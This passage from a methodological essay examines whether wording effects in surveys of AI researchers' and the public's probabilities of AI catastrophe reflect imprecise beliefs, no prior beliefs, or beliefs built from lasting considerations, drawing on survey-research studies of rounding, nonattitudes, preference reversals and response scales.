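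Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, applied a more detailed version of this method to seven waves of the survey from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. In any one wave, only 2% to 4% of people gave any answer between 6% and 94% that was not a multiple of 5. About half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. The study sorted people into seven rounding categories, from coarsest to finest, and about 80% stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one between one wave and the next.

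Rounding can make a small difference in belief look large, or create a difference where there is none. Someone whose exact belief is 6% will answer 5% if she rounds to the nearest five and 10% if she rounds to the nearest ten. The ESPAI medians for the general and loss-of-control questions also differed by five percentage points. But random assignment should have put similar numbers of people who round to the nearest ten in each group, so rounding explains the difference only if the wording also changed what people believed or how they rounded.

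### What happens when a survey accepts ranges

Answers to ordinary survey questions cannot show which of the two reasons for rounding applies, so Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities*, asked people directly. In the 2016 wave of the same survey, they asked a random subsample of people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. They chose dementia partly because no tool existed for estimating an individual's risk, and they expected many people to have only a vague idea of their own.

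After each numerical answer, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether the person had been rounding or approximating. Those who had been rounding could then give an exact figure or, if uncertain, a range. People could also give a range as their first answer, whereas interviewers in the main survey push for a single number.

Of 1,255 respondents, 35% said their first answer was exact, and 14% had rounded but could give a more exact figure. Another 47% had an imprecise probability, and nearly all of them gave a range. Only 6.5% of the whole sample had volunteered a range before the interviewer offered the option, so the usual format would have hidden most of this imprecision. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide.

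Better-educated people were less likely to round but more likely to have an imprecise probability. AI researchers may therefore be comfortable with numbers and still have only a range in mind.

Some researchers have suggested that an answer of 50% often means "I have no idea". Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found that most people who answered 50% had rounded heavily. In the dementia survey, about 70% of those who answered 50% also said they had rounded or approximated. But their ranges had a median width of 20 points, the same as for people who first gave other numbers. Of those who answered 0%, however, 73% said they meant exactly zero.

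The ranges also seem to reflect a lack of knowledge, not only loose wording. Giustinelli and colleagues asked some respondents how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance, and 42% had an imprecise probability. That share fell to 25% when the interviewer told them to suppose they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when told to suppose they certainly would. People who merely disliked exact numbers would have had no reason to become more precise.

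Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the answers people gave after the follow-up questions were their true beliefs, but acknowledge that the questions may have made some people think harder and change their minds. People can also make up a range as easily as a number, and of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain their first answer. About half of these missed it by more than ten points. Of the 78 people who gave a range first, more than 90% then chose a number inside it. For many people, then, the range seems to describe a belief they already had, but for a sizeable minority, either the range or the first number does not.

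### A belief that spans 1% to 20%

Suppose a researcher has thought about AI catastrophe and ruled out probabilities below 1% and above 20%, but cannot narrow the range further. Asked for one number in a survey, she writes 5%. If the question had been worded differently, she might have written 10%. Both numbers lie within her range, and neither misreports her belief, because she has no single probability to misreport. The difference between them does not show that she had no belief, because she had still ruled out answers such as 60%.

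Imprecision makes such a shift possible but does not explain its direction. If people picked numbers from their ranges at random, large groups given different wordings would have almost the same median. A wording that moves the median must also influence which part of the range people choose from. For example, a question that mentions loss of control may bring a specific disaster to mind and lead people to answer nearer the upper end of their range.

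Loss of control is the narrower event, so she can't sensibly answer 5% to ESPAI's general question and 10% to the loss-of-control question when she sees both together. She could give those answers on separate occasions by picking from different parts of her range.

She cannot consistently answer 1 in 15 million, the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause in the 1-in-X format, because it is 150,000 times smaller than the lowest probability she accepts. If she gave that answer, she would have changed her mind, misunderstood the question, or never had the belief that her 5% seemed to express.

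A wider range could contain both answers, but it would have to run from 1 in 15 million to at least 5%. That range is only about 5 percentage points wide, compared with the researcher's 19, and it rules out high probabilities, but for a disaster on this scale the ratio between the two ends matters more. With 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction amounts to about 530 expected deaths, comparable to a single major air disaster. A 5% chance amounts to 400 million, several times the death toll of the Second World War. Someone whose belief covers both has almost no view about how serious the risk is.

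A survey could test how much of the wording effect comes from imprecise beliefs by asking AI researchers for a range of probabilities, then asking each of them for a single probability some weeks later, using one of several wordings. If their beliefs are imprecise but real, most of the later answers should fall inside the earlier ranges, whichever wording the researchers saw. As a rough benchmark, about 30% of people in the dementia survey gave an answer outside their own range, even though both questions were about the same event and came in the same interview.

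## Why might wording effects show that no belief was there?

The no-belief reading holds that most respondents had no belief about the probability of AI catastrophe, not even a vague one, until someone asked. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people work out many of their preferences while answering. Most of the evidence concerns politics, gambling and health, so we also have to judge how much of it applies to AI.

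### Answers that change at random

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same Americans the same questions about public policy. The political scientist Philip Converse found that, on a typical question, only about 65% of them took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Their party loyalties were far more stable than their views on the parties' policies.

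Converse doubted that so many people had changed their minds. The overall split on each issue hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also typically correlated as strongly as answers two years apart, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two.

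Converse used the term "nonattitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. In the model he proposed, some people hold an opinion and never change it, while everyone else has no opinion and answers effectively at random in every interview.

Suppose that 40% of people hold opinions, split evenly between "agree" and "disagree", and the other 60% answer by coin toss. If "agree" is scored as +1 and "disagree" as −1, the correlation between two interviews is the average product of each person's two scores. People with opinions give the same answer both times, so their product is always +1. For coin-tossers, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages zero. The correlation is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. If everyone's answers instead drifted at the same steady rate, a correlation of 0.4 over two years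 would fall to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people had opinions. If 40% had one, 70% would take the same side twice (the 40%, plus half of the other 60% by chance). In fact 65% did, which implies that only about 30% had an opinion on a typical question.

Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave industries such as electric power and housing to private business. He chose it because it was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and because little had happened in those years to change the mind of anyone who had a view. He separated the people who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958 from those who had not. On his model, every switcher is a coin-tosser, so the switchers' answers in 1958 and 1960 should not correlate. The others are a mixture of opinion holders and coin-tossers who gave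 the same answer twice by chance, and from the proportions he predicted a correlation of 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the others. He concluded that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question.

Other questions fitted the model less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had sincerely changed their minds. Critics replied that unreliable questions could make people with real opinions look just as unstable. Converse had partly anticipated this objection. He found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview answered the standard question on it much more consistently. Since everyone got the same wording, he thought the instability must come largely from people who had no view.

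However, as Smith observes, the content of a question should not affect people who choose at random. If most ESPAI respondents had picked their percentages at random, the medians of the groups that saw the general and loss-of-control questions would have differed only by chance. The no-belief reading can therefore explain a wording effect only if people who have no belief take their answer from the question itself.

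### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Some people give opinions on laws they have almost certainly never heard of. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area for their opinion of a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side, according to Smith. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample a similar question about two real pieces of legislation that almost nobody could have heard of, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion.

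These shares fell to around one in ten when interviewers first gave people an explicit chance to say they had no opinion. Offering this option also changes answers to ordinary questions. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 4.7% of people said they did not know where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative when the interviewer did not mention that answer, and 22.4% said so when the interviewer did. Schuman and Presser found that offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who give that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points.

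An AI survey could borrow this method by first asking a random half of its respondents whether they had formed a view, and then asking them for a number. The answers would need careful interpretation, because "don't know" does not always mean "no opinion". In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45% of the people who gave that answer as torn between the alternatives. A researcher might likewise think about AI risk for years, find the arguments evenly matched, and decline to give a percentage.

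People who do answer a question about an unknown law are usually guessing at its meaning. Schuman and Presser asked about two obscure laws, one of which was the Monetary Control Act. As Smith reconstructs their reasoning, many people supported the Act because they wanted to curb inflation and its name suggested that it would. It was actually about bank regulation.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also found people in Britain giving opinions on issues that did not exist. They asked about a fictional Monetary Control Bill and Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% took a side on the first and 11% on the second, perhaps because respondents could also choose "neither support nor oppose", as between a fifth and a quarter did. Those who took a side supported the monetary bill by two to one but split evenly on the trade bill. Labour supporters were more likely than others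 to favour the trade bill, and Sturgis and Smith suspect they thought it was about aid and debt relief for poor countries. Random answers would not produce a two-to-one majority or a difference between parties.

This counts against Converse's model but supports the no-belief reading, because it shows that answers can follow a pattern without reporting an earlier opinion on the subject. An engineer who dislikes alarmism might answer 1% whenever anyone asks about extinction, and a colleague who distrusts technology companies might answer 20%, though neither has ever considered how likely extinction is. Their numbers would be consistent over time and would fit their other attitudes. Whether they have "no belief" is then partly a matter of definition, because they have a real attitude, but it is about alarmists or companies rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

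The British results also suggest that experts may be more inclined than others to supply an answer. On the trade bill, people who knew more about politics were less likely to take a side, but people who described themselves as interested in politics were much more likely to. Each step up the scale of interest raised the odds by around 150%, and the effect was stronger when people had declared their interest just before the question. Sturgis and Smith had expected this because they thought some people see themselves as the sort of person who ought to have an opinion. Researchers invited to forecast the future of AI because they have published at a leading AI conference are under similar pressure. Their technical knowledge would probably keep them from endorsing an invented algorithm, but it is much less clear that it lets them estimate the probability of extinction.

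Unlike an invented law, AI catastrophe is something AI researchers have heard of, but pollsters can run into the same problem with real subjects. In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott raise this problem about the USA Patriot Act, which the public knew little about, and warn that pollsters may create opinions by asking for them. In a 1970s Gallup poll, 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but a quarter of them did not know whether the budget was balanced, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was.

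Someone who doesn't know the facts may still have an opinion. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing its current level, because he objects to having a minimum wage at all. A person could likewise have a settled view that AI is dangerous without being able to describe any way it could cause a disaster. The studies of invented laws show that people can answer without a prior opinion, and that a large minority will. They don't estimate how many ESPAI respondents did so.

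### Preferences that depend on how one asks

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can contradict themselves even when they understand a question completely. In the first experiment in their 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 male students considered pairs of bets, each made up of a fairly safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

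The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time. For each bet, they had to imagine owning a ticket to play it and name the lowest price they would sell the ticket for.

Of the 173 students, 127 later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, though anyone who would rather play the safe bet ought to want more money for it. The students also rated the strength of their preferences, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so they had not been choosing carelessly between bets they liked equally. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and then reduce it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they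 give the odds more weight.

In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money and made each decision three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered one student a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points (otherwise losing 100) and an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 (otherwise losing 150). He chose the first, safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the second at 500, 650 and 550.

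If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, a series of trades he would accept can leave him with fewer points and no bet. He pays 550 points for the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet because he prefers it, and then sells the safe bet for 400, losing 150 points overall.

He gave nearly the same answer each time he was asked the same question, but his answers contradicted each other when the question changed. The same could happen in an AI survey. Every year, a researcher might answer 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10,000 when asked for odds. Anyone who saw only the percentages or only the odds would think the researcher had a stable belief.

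Preference reversals proved hard to get rid of. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where people bet chips worth 25 cents each. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen objections, including that subjects might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals remained.

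Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than simply revealing them. The no-belief reading takes the same view of stated probabilities: people construct a probability when asked for one, rather than reporting a belief they already held.

Later experiments clarified why the answers change. In one study, about 90% of the reversals came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot. Another study replaced the cash prizes with things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, and the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic and his colleagues infer that people give extra weight to information in the same units as their answer, so a prize in dollars influences a price in dollars more than a non-cash prize does.

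When the college graduates switched to 1-in-X answers, they had just read examples in the same units, which were easy to use as a scale. That could help to explain why their estimates of extinction risk fell so much.

The overpricing of long shots is also a problem for defining degrees of belief through bets, as de Finetti did, to avoid relying on survey numbers. A ticket on an unlikely catastrophe is a long shot, so the price a person names for it may imply a higher probability than her choices between bets would.

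These experiments give only limited support to the no-belief reading, because the students knew the probabilities and had to decide what they wanted, whereas an AI researcher has to decide what is likely. A want may exist only in the ways a person expresses it, but a probability estimate can draw on what the person already knows. For example, someone who has never wondered how many days it rained last year has no number in mind before she is asked, but she already has relevant beliefs from what she remembers, and she can use them to construct a fairly good estimate.

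### Arbitrary levels and sensible comparisons

A person's answers can be consistent with each other even when their overall level is arbitrary. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described an experiment in which students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would pay it for each of several products. They then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher digits gave prices that were 57% to 107% higher, depending on the product. But the students still compared products sensibly, and nearly all would pay more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

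The college graduates' estimates show a similar pattern. Their medians for AI and for all causes both fell sharply, but the ratio between the two changed little. The graduates may have had a real view about how much of the danger comes from AI, but none about how large the danger is.

But the original experiment has not replicated well. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated it with ordinary goods in 2012, they found only very weak effects, and they found none when people valued lotteries. Random digits are also probably a poor model for AI surveys, because people have no reason to think their social security numbers are relevant, but may reasonably suppose that a researcher chose the examples in a question for their relevance.

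### Writing 50% to mean "I don't know"

When surveys ask people to write down the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many write 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that this excess disappears when people choose from a scale that spells out the possible answers. They concluded that some people write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech can mean having no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, describe such people as using the number without intending a probability of 50%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treat the excess 50s as a problem for anyone who relies on the figures, and examine how to redistribute them among other answers.

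This is the clearest case of people stating a probability without having one in mind. It fits the no-belief reading unusually well because people stopped giving the number as soon as they had a better way to answer.

In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked a nationally representative Dutch sample to estimate their chances of dying, catching flu and experiencing other health-related events. They randomly assigned people to type a percentage, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line with a magnifier for finer answers. Both lines led to fewer answers of 50%, and fewer of 0% or 100%, than typing did. The reduction was greatest among people less comfortable with numbers.

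But in every format, the answers correlated with people's health behaviour and with what later happened to them, and the lines seemed at most slightly better than typing. A survey can therefore contain many numbers that stand for "I don't know" and still measure something real. In the dementia survey, people who answered 50% went on to state ranges no wider than anyone else's, which is a reason not to dismiss every 50%.

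ESPAI respondents typed their percentages, the format that produces the spike at 50. A surplus of 50s would affect the mean far more than the median. Suppose a tenth of the people who answered the general extinction question wrote 50 to mean they had no idea. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 12.4%. The median would only move to the answer 45% of the way up the original ranking, which could easily still be 5% because people favour round numbers.

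The no-belief reading therefore needs another explanation for the median of 5%. Perhaps people use 5% for events that seem unlikely in the same way they use 50% for events that could go either way, and mean something like "probably not, but who knows". This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by giving a random group a scale with several options below 1%. If the 5% answers scattered across the new options, they would resemble the Dutch 50% answers. If most people still chose 5%, that would be evidence that they meant 5%.

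### Does AI catastrophe invite made-up answers?

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who did much of the research on 50% answers, listed conditions in a 1991 article under which people can be expected to have worked-out values for a survey to find. They included familiarity with the subject, experience of the consequences, public discussion, and a question in a familiar form. Where these are missing, people have only general values and must derive an answer from them on the spot. Although Fischhoff was writing about values, the same conditions are a reasonable guide to when people will have to construct a probability. People should be more likely to construct one when the subject is new, the units are unfamiliar, or they lack feedback or practice.

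Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can base an estimate on how often it has occurred. Only some respondents are new to the topic, however. The specialists in XPT had worked on such risks, whereas few ESPAI respondents had thought extensively about AI's social impacts, and few members of the public think of AI unprompted as a cause of extinction.

Nobody gets feedback on whether their probability of AI catastrophe is right. Feedback may be the most important of the conditions, because according to Slovic, economists eliminated preference reversals only in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and were harshly penalized for inconsistency. Nobody can build such a market for human extinction. Superforecasters have had years of feedback on short-run questions, but they can't use it to tell whether 0.4% is a better estimate than 4% for an event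 that has never occurred.

Practice varies more. XPT participants spent months revising and defending their forecasts, while a typical ESPAI respondent entered a number and did not revisit it. Some people in the field also share their "p(doom)", slang for a personal probability of AI catastrophe, in casual conversation. Because they are used to repeating a number, they will probably have one ready for the next survey, but they get little practice at checking whether it is any good.

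AI researchers use percentages all the time, so the units in ESPAI were familiar to them, but even a modest change of units can affect people's estimates. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of people who use avalanche forecasts in Scotland, found that estimates were in some cases lower when people stated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche than when they gave a percentage chance. One suggested reason is that people giving a frequency first imagine an avalanche and then imagine it among a hundred slopes, which makes it seem rarer. The differences were much smaller than those among the college graduates, whose examples and denominators reached into the millions.

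Given these conditions, made-up answers should be most common among the public, less common among ESPAI respondents and least common among XPT participants. The known wording effects fit that order, since the college graduates' estimates moved far more than those of ESPAI respondents. But the two surveys changed different things, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the order.

### The argument, premise by premise

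The case for the no-belief reading can now be stated as an argument with four premises (1, 2, 4 and 5) and two conclusions.

1. People's stated probabilities of AI catastrophe change a great deal when the wording or answer format changes and the event stays the same.
2. Someone who already held a probability would state roughly the same one in either version.
3. Therefore many respondents held no probability before the question.
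4. People who have no opinion on a subject will often give a definite answer if a survey asks for one.
5. AI catastrophe has the features that lead people to construct answers during questioning.
6. Therefore many stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are numbers that respondents produced for the survey, and do not report an earlier belief.

The studies of invented laws establish premise 4. Premise 5 is true of the public and partly true of experts. Premise 1 is well supported for the college graduates, but nobody has published the same comparison for AI researchers. The researchers' answers to the extinction questions also changed much less.

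Premise 2 is the weakest. It assumes that people who hold a belief report it without much distortion, so a large distortion must mean they had no belief. Smith notes that survey researchers commonly made a similar assumption, that wording has little effect on people with settled opinions. If so, wording should have the most effect on people with little education or interest in politics. Schuman and Presser found that, more often than not, it affected these people no more than anyone else, though where there was a difference, they were usually the more affected group.

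The premise is also more plausible for large effects than for small ones, because an imprecise belief is much more compatible with answers shifting from 5% to 10% than from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

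## Can wording shift the answers of people who do have a belief?

Studies that reworded questions about political opinions and plain facts, such as how much television people watch, suggest that wording can change people's answers even when they have an opinion or a true figure to report.

### A stable opinion, badly measured

Philip Converse explained unstable answers by supposing that most people had no opinion and answered at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's interviews but assumed instead that people do have opinions, which vague questions and answer categories make hard to report. He concluded that this vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

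In a model of this kind, each answer is the person's true opinion plus an error that varies from one interview to the next. Suppose people's opinions on a seven-point scale have a variance (a measure of spread) of 2, and the errors have a variance of 3. If the errors are unrelated to the opinions and to each other, the correlation between answers in two interviews is the opinions' share of the total variance, 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The correlation is the same whether the interviews are two or four years apart, because nobody's opinion has changed. Converse's model also produces a correlation of 0.4 if 40% of people have fixed opinions and 60% answer at random, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which model is right.

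Achen had some evidence that the questions were at fault. Converse had to revise them for members of Congress, who found the simplistic wording hard to answer. Achen also estimated that people differed little in how well they understood the questions. If ignorance were the cause, he should have found large differences. He assumed that the error in a person's answer doesn't depend on their opinion, which is probably false, since someone who strongly agrees can only err towards the middle of the scale. To check whether this affected his results, he merged the answer categories into three, which should have made the problem worse, and got almost identical results.

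The ESPAI extinction questions leave similar room for error. A researcher who gives human extinction a 2% chance and a permanent dictatorship 6% might answer 2% or 8%, depending on whether she counts the dictatorship as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

If errors are lowering the correlation, averaging several questions on the same subject should raise it, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With ten questions, the error variance in the example falls from 3 to 0.3, and the correlation rises to 2/2.3, or 0.87. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this with American surveys and argued that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions from interviews in 1992 and 1996. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) recalculated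 the scale's stability for people with different levels of political knowledge. In the middle fifth, the correlation between the two years rose from 0.38 for a single question to 0.70 for all 25. It rose from 0.22 to 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth and from 0.49 to 0.86 in the most knowledgeable.

But averaging reduces random variation from any source, as Freeder and colleagues point out, so the rise does not show that the variation came from bad questions. The correlation would rise even if Converse were right. Suppose that 40% of people take the same side on all ten questions in every interview, and the other 60% toss a coin for each question. The coin-tossers' averages fall near the middle of the scale, and the correlation again rises from 0.4 to 0.87, although most people have no opinion.

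Freeder and colleagues compared how stable answers were among people who knew where the parties or candidates stood and people who did not. They used six sets of repeated interviews from the United States and Britain, each with four economic questions. The correlation between interviews averaged 0.82 among people who placed both sides correctly on all four questions, and 0.34 among those who did so on none. If error had been hiding stable opinions in the second group, averaging more questions should have made their answers more stable, but it barely did. They estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a typical issue.

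This is good evidence that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves. It doesn't show that the other 60% to 80% have no opinion, since an opinion can change from one interview to the next. Stable opinions also don't always come from thinking about the issue. Among people who knew the parties' positions, those with stable opinions were mostly those who agreed with their own party, and some had probably just adopted its view. A researcher who identifies with people worried about AI, or with people who dismiss the worry, could likewise pick up a percentage from them and repeat it for years.

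Neither random error nor random answering can explain a wording effect. When the medians of two large random groups differ, the wording must have shifted many people's answers in the same direction.

### Answers built from lasting reasons

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed one way wording could shift the answers of people who do have a belief. They argue that most people don't have a ready-made opinion on each question but do have a mix of considerations, meaning reasons for taking one side or the other, and that on most issues some of these conflict. In their theory, people answer a question by averaging whichever considerations are on their minds, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to be among them.

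One interviewee, a teacher, wanted higher government spending in May 1987 because schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had not obviously changed his or her mind about either point, and may have believed both all along but thought of a different one each time.

The teacher was part of a survey that interviewed 457 Americans in May and 360 of them again in June. Interviewers had half of the respondents answer a policy question and then asked them what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk about the question's main ideas before answering it, and about three-quarters of this group voiced some conflict or ambivalence on each issue.

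The direction of the considerations people mentioned also correlated with their answers. The correlation was about 0.7 in each interview when people explained an answer they had just given, and about 0.4 when the remarks came before the answer. The higher figure may be inflated, because people asked to explain themselves tend to think of reasons that justify what they just said. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the difference to coding errors, but self-justification would produce the same pattern.

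A better test is whether people with conflicting considerations change sides more often. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, 87% to 96% of those whose remarks in both interviews all favored one side took the same side both times, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, only 50% to 59% did, though there were at most 11 such people on any issue. Remarks from a single interview predicted almost nothing about who would change sides, since people could sound sure of their answer in May and equally sure of the opposite answer in June.

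Zaller and Feldman illustrate the theory with a person who has four liberal considerations for every conservative one. If she answers from the first that comes to mind, she will take the liberal side 80% of the time. If half of a population is like her and the other half has the reverse mixture, the chance that someone takes the same side in two interviews is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. This is close to the 65% that Converse found. Converse took his figure to mean that only a minority had opinions, but everyone in this population has a lasting tendency toward one side.

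The same population reproduces Converse's finding that, among people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958, the 1958 answers did not predict the 1960 answers. Someone who leans liberal has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance of answering "liberal" and then "conservative", and the same chance of answering in the opposite order. The direction of her switch is therefore no evidence of which way she leans, so her second answer can't predict her third. Among people who did not switch, the correlation between the second and third answers would be 0.53, and Converse found 0.49. His test ruled out gradual changes of mind, but it could not distinguish people who answer at random from people who lean one way.

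The theory can also explain systematic wording effects. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked another random group whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% were willing to admit communist ones. The first question presumably reminded people of fairness, which they already valued. In experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, earlier questions had the most influence on people who said they had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Their answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, and by 36 on defence spending, while other people's answers did not move. These people cared about the issue and had reasons on both sides, so the shifts don't show that they had no thoughts about it.

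Zaller and Feldman wrote about how people choose sides, but their idea extends to probabilities. Suppose a researcher knows eight things that bear on AI catastrophe. Four are reassuring, such as the failure of many past predictions of doom, and each alone would lead her to estimate a 1% chance. The other four are worrying, such as the pressure on companies to hurry, and each alone would lead her to estimate 15%. When she answers a survey, four of the eight come to mind and she averages their estimates.

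- A neutral question brings up two of each kind, and she answers (1 + 1 + 15 + 15)/4 = 8%.
- A question that mentions loss of control brings up three worrying considerations and one reassuring one, and she answers (1 + 15 + 15 + 15)/4 = 11.5%.
- A question that follows a list of unlikely disasters brings up three reassuring considerations and one worrying one, and she answers (1 + 1 + 1 + 15)/4 = 4.5%.

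She learned nothing between these answers, and the eight considerations stayed the same. The no-belief reading is right that she had none of the three percentages in mind before the question. But a colleague who knew only the four reassuring considerations would have answered 1% every time, so the survey did not create the difference between the two of them. This is a third position between the two readings, in which people construct the number when asked, but from lasting considerations.

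The example also shows a limit to this explanation. An average can't be lower than its lowest input, so no selection from her eight considerations can produce an answer under 1%. Selective recall could therefore explain why the median was 10% for ESPAI's loss-of-control question but 5% for the general one. It can't explain why the college graduates' median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, unless they already had reasons that pointed to a chance of one in many millions. The examples of lightning deaths and future presidents may have given them such a reason, but then much of the second answer came from the questionnaire.

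Wording should have less effect on people who have more considerations to draw on. If a question adds one worrying consideration that suggests 15% to a single one that suggests 8%, the average rises to 11.5%. If it adds the same consideration to nine that average 8%, the average rises only to 8.7%. This would be a reason to expect smaller wording effects among specialists, provided that the question adds a consideration and does not change which ones they recall. If it makes them more likely to recall worrying considerations, having more to recall does not reduce the effect.

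Zaller and Feldman predicted that people who talked through an issue before answering would give more stable answers, because they would have more considerations in mind. But among the less politically aware, these people's answers were less stable on all three issues. On whether government should guarantee jobs, for instance, the correlation between interviews was 0.45, against 0.68 for people given the other version of the survey. The comparison was not quite fair, because only that other version let people say they had no interest in the issue, which probably removed many of the least stable respondents. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had separately found in experiments that giving reasons can make people's reported attitudes less reliable, perhaps because they neglect their feelings in favour of whatever is easy to put into words. So a survey that makes AI researchers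 write out their arguments first will not necessarily get closer to what they believed beforehand.

### Wording effects on facts

Opinions are hard to check, but some survey questions have a true answer, such as how much television a person watches. *Response scales* (Schwarz et al., 1985) describes two experiments on this question, one with 132 adults and one with 79 employees. Some people chose from a low scale, which ran from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than 2½ hours". Others chose from a high scale, which started at "up to 2½ hours" and divided longer viewing into several steps. In one of the experiments, 16.2% of people given the low scale reported watching more than 2½ hours a day, compared with 37.5% of people given the high scale (Schwarz, 1987).

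Each person in the two groups had watched some average amount of television, and the scale could not have changed that amount. According to Schwarz (1991), people assume that the extremes of the scale match the extremes in the population, then choose an answer by placing themselves in this distribution. A person who thinks she watches about as much as most people will choose an option near the middle, whatever amount that option lists. Other researchers have found that high scales also raise the amounts that people report spending.

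The television experiment shows that answers can shift a great deal even when there is something real to measure, but not that people had a belief about their viewing. Few of them can have known their daily average, and most probably worked it out from vague memories and the response scale, so they may have had no particular number in mind. Unlike in AI surveys, a researcher could check the television reports against a diary or a meter. No record exists of the probability a person held before being asked about AI.

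The explanation suggests that AI researchers' answers would depend on the ranges a survey offered them. If the options ran from "less than 0.001%" to "more than 1%", the middle option would look like the normal view, and people who considered themselves about as worried as their colleagues might choose it. If the options ran from "less than 5%" to "more than 50%", the same people would choose a much higher probability.

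Schwarz (1990) divides answering a question into four tasks, which are understanding it, recalling relevant information, working out an answer and reporting it. Wording can interfere with any of them. A researcher may misread "disempowerment", recall mainly frightening scenarios, combine her reasons badly, or translate a clear sense of the danger badly into odds. If wording distorts only how she reports her answer, her belief is unchanged, but if it distorts what she recalls or how she works out an answer, this shows that she was still forming her estimate. The final number looks the same in each case, so a wording effect is a poor guide to which task was distorted.

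### Do people with strong opinions resist?

Survey researchers long assumed that question wording has little effect on the answers of people with strong opinions. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this assumption with 27 experiments in telephone surveys of American adults from 1974 to 1984. In each experiment, random halves of the sample answered different versions of a question, and then everyone reported how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to them, or how certain they were.

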